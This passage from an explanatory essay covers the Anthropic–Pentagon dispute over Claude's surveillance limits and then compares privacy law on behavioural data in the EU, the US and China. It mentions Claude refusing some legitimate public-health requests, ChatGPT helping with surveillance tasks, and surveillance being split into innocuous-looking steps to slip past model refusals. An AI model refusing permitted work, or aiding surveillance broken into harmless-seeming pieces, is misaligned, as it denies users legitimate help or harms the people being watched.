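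The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes how Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

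The disagreement about surveillance was about what the law already allowed. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. But because of the data broker loophole, a contract for every lawful use would seem to let the department use Claude to analyse location and browsing records it had bought. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to such a contract.

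The Atlantic reported that the talks broke down because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. This report and the Pentagon's denial could both be true if the department did not consider it surveillance to analyse data it had bought.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two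 sides had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired data. Amodei had told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a chance to respond first. The law Hegseth used in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

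The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other supply chain risk law. On 25 September it ruled two to one that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out.

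### Can a supplier's terms limit state surveillance?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that sometimes nobody else has set any. When Anthropic refused, Congress had not closed the data broker loophole, and the public could not see what the Pentagon planned to do with bought data. The refusal also drew public attention to the issue. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

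Suppliers have restrained governments before. Google made the Virginia police narrow their request in Chatrie's case, and Paragon ended its contracts in Italy. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for protests. It could do this because the work passed through its own service. Such checks miss a good deal, however. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found that the public version of ChatGPT often gave substantive help with surveillance tasks.

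Anthropic had far less control over the Pentagon than OpenAI had over those accounts. Judge Lin described the limits in Anthropic's military policy as purely contractual. The company could not see military users' prompts or enforce the limits technically. If an analyst had used Claude to search records of Americans' movements, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even when the company cannot see those requests. But the model may also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Surveillance can also look harmless when it is split into small tasks. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies could reliably block de-anonymisation,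 because each step resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

Another objection is democratic, since nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), its response to Judge Lin's decision. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do when they need it. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon telephoned for permission in real time, which would be a serious problem in a war.

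This objection is strong against a supplier that could switch off a weapon halfway through an operation, which Anthropic could not do. It had set out its two limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or do the work itself. Still, a company's managers decide whom its limits protect. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected the foreigners whom the NSA watches under PRISM, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

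The supplier's greatest weakness is that a government can replace it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). In September its technology chief said that 90 per cent of classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon several months of work. It could have prevented the use of AI on Americans' data only if every capable supplier had also refused.

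Even that would not be enough, because some developers publish the files that make up their models. Anyone can run these open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they are used or withdraw them. A government would not need the most capable model either, since models from 2023 could already infer a stranger's home town or income from forum posts.

Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the Washington ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, companies with large military contracts will have a strong reason to agree to any demand the law allows. A statute against analysing purchased data about Americans without a warrant would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon chose, and even if the Pentagon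 ran the model itself.

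## Which laws limit what companies may do with behavioural data?

A privacy law binds every company that handles the data, whereas a supplier's terms bind only the customer who accepts them. Privacy laws treat two earlier cases very differently: a weather app company that wants to sell its users' locations, and a chatbot company that wants to use a man's questions about his knee to choose advertisements. In the European Union, each company needs a legal reason to use the data at all. In most of the United States, it may use the data unless a particular law forbids it. Chinese law restricts companies heavily but the state hardly at all.

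### The weather app in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, lists six legal grounds for using personal data. One of them allows the weather app to read a woman's location, because it needs the location to show her the forecast she asked for. Selling the location is a separate use and needs its own ground. The company could claim a "legitimate interest" in making money, but it would have to weigh that against her interests, and few people who check the weather expect a stranger to buy a record of their movements. In practice it needs her consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A single "Continue" button that covers both the forecast and the sale does not meet that standard.

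Two further rules apply even if she agrees. Data minimisation means an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A forecast requires her town a few times a day, not her street every few minutes. Purpose limitation restricts later uses, so a buyer that obtained the data for advertising cannot simply turn it into a credit score. *Oberster Gerichtshof*, by the Viennese privacy campaign group noyb, reports that Austria's Supreme Court found the credit agency CRIF had broken this rule by collecting data from companies that sell addresses.

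The rules are stricter for sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation, which normally require explicit consent. In October 2026 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the ad exchange Xandr €8.6 million over data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr, now part of Microsoft, had relayed the data to potentially thousands of firms between July 2018 and April 2020, according to Rijo (2026), in *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data*. The regulator treated the fact that someone used Grindr as data about their sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* reports the ruling that each company jointly responsible for the data must check for itself that the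 consent is valid and covers its own use. Few of the companies that receive a bid request could make that check in a tenth of a second.

Similarly, the company needs the man's message to answer him through its chatbot, but not to advertise to him. Because he mentions an operation and a medicine for depression, it would need his explicit consent to use the message for advertising. This helps to explain why Meta does not use chats for advertising in the EU.

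### Paying to avoid tracking

Meta has tried three legal grounds for its personalised advertising in Europe. It first argued that the advertisements were part of its contract with users, but the Irish regulator rejected this argument in January 2023. It then claimed a legitimate interest, which the EU's Court of Justice rejected in July. In November 2023 it turned to consent, but users who refused had to pay for a subscription that started at €9.99 a month, or about €120 a year. That is roughly twice what Meta earned from advertising per daily user worldwide in 2025, although Meta earns more than that average from European users.

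Critics call this "pay or consent" and doubt that anyone agrees freely when refusal costs €120. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that in most cases large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only these two options (quoted in Ginn, *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Validity of the “Consent or Pay” Model*). Meta replies that the 2023 judgment allowed subscriptions as an alternative, according to Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*. Meta has a point, since the court did mention "an appropriate fee", but the court also required the alternative to be equivalent and did not decide what fee would be appropriate.

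Meta is appealing a fine under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to offer people who refuse tracking an equivalent service that uses less of their data. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had offered no such service and fined it €200 million, about ten hours of its advertising revenue. Meta says the decision forces an "unviable business model" on it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But in December 2025 the company promised, for the first time, a free version with advertisements that are less personalised, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

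*Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, examines the screens that Meta introduced that January. Users first choose between paying and seeing advertisements, and only then learn that there are two kinds of advertising. The less personalised version interrupts them with advertising breaks, which BEUC points out are not a necessary result of having less data. Meta has at least removed a screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the second choice. BEUC campaigns on the issue and did not measure how users behaved, but its description of the screens is easy to check. Its best argument is about the breaks, because a service that Meta has deliberately made more annoying is hard to call equivalent.

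The next ruling concerns Facebook's use of the word "free". In 2015 its registration page said that Facebook "is and remains free", and German consumer groups sued. On 19 November 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, proposed that a company may not call a service free if users must let it exploit their data commercially. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) notes that the judges do not have to follow her. Medina would still let companies offer services in exchange for data, as long as they were honest about it. This fits awkwardly with privacy law, because treating data as payment makes Meta's two options look like two prices for one product, whereas people should not have to buy back their privacy if it is a right.

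### Fines, delays and side effects

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but regulators are slow to impose them.

| Company fined for tracking or advertising | Complaint | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Ireland) | May 2018 | January 2023 | €390 million |
| LinkedIn (Ireland) | May 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million |
| Criteo (France) | November 2018 | June 2023 | €40 million |
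| Xandr (Norway) | January 2020 | October 2026 | €8.6 million |
| Fnac Darty (France) | 2023 | 2026 | €7 million |

The last case began when noyb complained that the retailer's apps tracked users without consent. noyb lists 890 cases, of which 408 are pending. Part of the delay comes from a rule for cross-border cases that gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google and several others, that country is Ireland. From April 2027 a new regulation will set deadlines for these cases. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, which is less than Meta earns from advertising in two weeks.

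The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites to measure the GDPR's effect on tracking. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology companies when dealing with EU visitors. But they tended to drop small companies and keep Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers. The most likely explanation is that websites expected regulators to enforce the law and then saw that they had not.

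Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that tracked travellers for booking sites. The number of people the company could see fell by 12.5 per cent, but it could track the rest for longer. The economists suggest that privacy-conscious visitors used to delete their cookies, which made one person look like several, and that once these visitors could opt out, they disappeared from the data and no longer distorted it. Advertisers then paid more for each remaining person, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

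The largest estimated loss from the GDPR concerns phone apps. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app shop and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. They calculate that this eventually reduces the value people get from apps by about a third. The exits and the fall in new arrivals are well documented, but the estimated loss of value comes from a model of how often new apps become hits, and it leaves out the value of privacy. Losing an app because its developer could not explain how it used people's data may matter little.

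### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of AI even with people's consent. Since February 2025 nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signs, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore may not use AI to monitor its workers' moods from their voices, though it may do so with customers. The ban does not cover written text, so it does not stop an employer from using a language model to judge employees' moods from their emails, although the GDPR still applies.

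Police in the EU may use live face recognition in public places only to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Searching recorded footage is legal under looser rules, many of which the EU has postponed. The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Member states gave the AI changes final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes took effect in July.

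The rest of the Omnibus, which would change the GDPR and the cookie rules, is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record that could identify somebody might still fall outside the GDPR when some companies hold it. Privacy groups feared this would exempt the identifiers that advertisers use. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the change on 21 October 2026. But the Council agreed to let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many AI companies already rely on this ground, so the Council would settle a legal dispute more than create a new permission.

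The Council also rejected the Commission's most popular idea, which was to let people set a tracking preference once, for instance in their browser, and require websites to respect it. Instead, the Council would exempt more kinds of cookie from consent, such as those that count visitors, and bar sites from asking again for four months. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had opposed the browser setting because they feared it would hurt European business. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the three institutions must then negotiate a common text.

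According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission says the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, which is about €11 for each person in the EU. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls for lawmakers to reject the package entirely. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's version from the other side, arguing that it gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The most regrettable part of the Council's text is the loss of the browser setting, which would have helped both ordinary users and small websites.

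### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate laws cover fields such as medical records held by doctors and credit files, but a weather app falls under none of them. The main federal limit is the FTC's power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If the app promises not to sell locations and then sells them, it has deceived its users. If it discloses the sale deep in its privacy policy, the FTC has to argue that the practice is unfair, which requires showing a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

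The FTC has made this argument successfully against location brokers. In January 2024 it reached a settlement with X-Mode, which had not told users of its own apps that their locations would go to government contractors. The order barred X-Mode from selling data about sensitive places and required it to check that its suppliers had obtained consent. It included no fine, because the FTC usually cannot impose one for a first offence. Such orders also bind only the company named in them, so they do not stop new brokers from opening.

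About twenty US states have passed general privacy laws, and most let a company collect and sell ordinary data until the customer objects. They usually require consent for sensitive data, including precise location. Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise location data even with consent, so a large weather app could not lawfully sell a Maryland user's movements. These laws restrict chatbots less, because the right to refuse targeted advertising generally covers only what people do on other companies' sites. A chatbot company may therefore use most of the conversations on its own service to choose the advertisements it shows, but it needs consent to use what someone says about a diagnosis.

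California has tried to make refusing easier. Under its Delete Act, a resident can use a single state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their data, so the woman with the weather app does not need to know which broker holds her movements. The site opened in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days. A broker that ignores a request faces a penalty of $200 a day, so ignoring 10,000 people for a month could cost it $60 million. Deletion also stops government agencies from buying the record later. But the Act does not cover the app, because she deals with it directly. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell a person's data, much like the idea the EU's Council rejected.

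Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose surveillance pricing. The rule does not limit the price, but a customer who sees the notice can look elsewhere or check the price again without logging in. In 2025, legislators in California and Colorado proposed outright bans on surveillance pricing, but neither proposal passed that year.

State enforcement can be severe, and a determined prosecutor seems to matter as much as a comprehensive law. Texas won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024 over face recognition and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025 over location tracking and other complaints. Both settlements were larger than the largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion.

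Congress has come close to passing a national privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill with data minimisation rules by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor failed in 2024. Legislators disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue and whether a federal law should override stronger state ones. Businesses want one national rule in place of twenty state laws, but Californians would lose existing protections if that rule were weaker than their own. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to start again in January 2027 with the same two disputes.

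### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR in many ways. The weather app would need the woman's separate consent to sell her location, and a company that uses algorithms to advertise must offer an option that does not depend on personal characteristics. The law also forbids companies to use automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices, which is stricter than New York's notice requirement. Fines can reach 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover. In 2022 the authorities fined the taxi-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, for offences that included illegally collecting the facial data of 107 million passengers. Didi had also defied regulators by listing its shares in New York, so privacy may not have been the only reason the fine was so large.

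China's privacy law also applies to government bodies, but they don't need consent to use personal data for their legal duties, and they don't have to tell people when doing so would hinder their work. No independent regulator or court is likely to stop the police. People in China may therefore have better protection than most Americans against data brokers who want their location, but almost none against the police. Unlike the Party in Orwell's novel, which had no companies to restrain, a government that allows private companies but wants to know more about people than those companies do has a reason to pass a strict privacy law.

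### Can people protect their own data?

Most of these laws give people information and leave the choices to them. In *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, also a law professor, argue that this approach is "a dead end". Solove had earlier used Kafka to show how powerless people are against databases. He and Hartzog now emphasise how readily Kafka's characters submit to authority and blame themselves. Solove and Hartzog expect people who are given control over their data to give it up immediately, even without manipulative design. They think the law should instead limit what companies can do with data, whatever individuals agree to.

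The burden of choosing supports critics of laws that rely on individual consent. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, at a national cost of $781 billion in lost time. AI makes an informed choice harder, because people who agree to share forum posts or film ratings cannot foresee what a model will infer from them. Nor can they consent for others, such as the friends whose numbers are in an address book uploaded to ChatGPT. The industry's support for individual control is also suggestive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that technology executives promoted the idea at every one of more than fifteen Senate committee hearings between 2015 and 2020.

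But people do not always give up control of their data, as the response to Apple's tracking prompt showed. In a 2020 study of cookie banners by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but it suggests that design explains much of people's apparent indifference. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Solove and Hartzog's. Control fails when people must make separate choices for hundreds of companies, and works better when a single choice binds all of them, as with Apple's prompt and California's deletion site. Neither can help when nobody can foresee that a company will find certain data useful, and the case for limiting the companies themselves is much stronger there.

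The simplest limit would be a ban on targeted advertising. Since 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has forbidden online platforms to use children's personal data to target advertisements at them, or to use sensitive data such as religion or health to target anyone. A 2022 bill in Congress would have banned nearly all targeting based on personal data, but it made no progress. It would still have let advertisers choose a town or the subject of a page, so a shop could have advertised running shoes beside an article about marathons. Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council doubts, in noyb's *Privacy win*, that today's surveillance-based advertising "can be lawful at all".

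The advertising industry objects that a ban on behavioural advertising would cut publishers' earnings per view by about 30 per cent and make shops on Facebook pay about 31 per cent more for each new customer. These figures come from small-scale tests, and a general ban would probably cost less than they suggest. A ban would not affect the data that companies collect for lending, insurance or pricing.

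Hartzog and Neil Richards have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company to use people's data against their interests, much as a lawyer may not exploit a client's secrets. The duty suits the chatbot case well, because the company could use what the man says about his knee to help him but not to sell him a brace he does not need, even if he had clicked "agree". Its weakness is that someone must decide what his interests are. In 2019, David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. If they are right, the duty would either change little or amount to a ban on the business.

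Competition policy, which Doctorow favours, aims to reduce the companies' power to impose their terms. The GDPR briefly strengthened Google and Facebook, so privacy law may need competition policy alongside it. The two can also conflict. In September 2025 the judge in the American search case ordered Google to share some of its data on users' searches with rivals. Google has appealed, arguing in part that this would endanger its users' privacy. That argument is convenient for a company protecting its main asset, but the order would still give more companies records of what people searched for.
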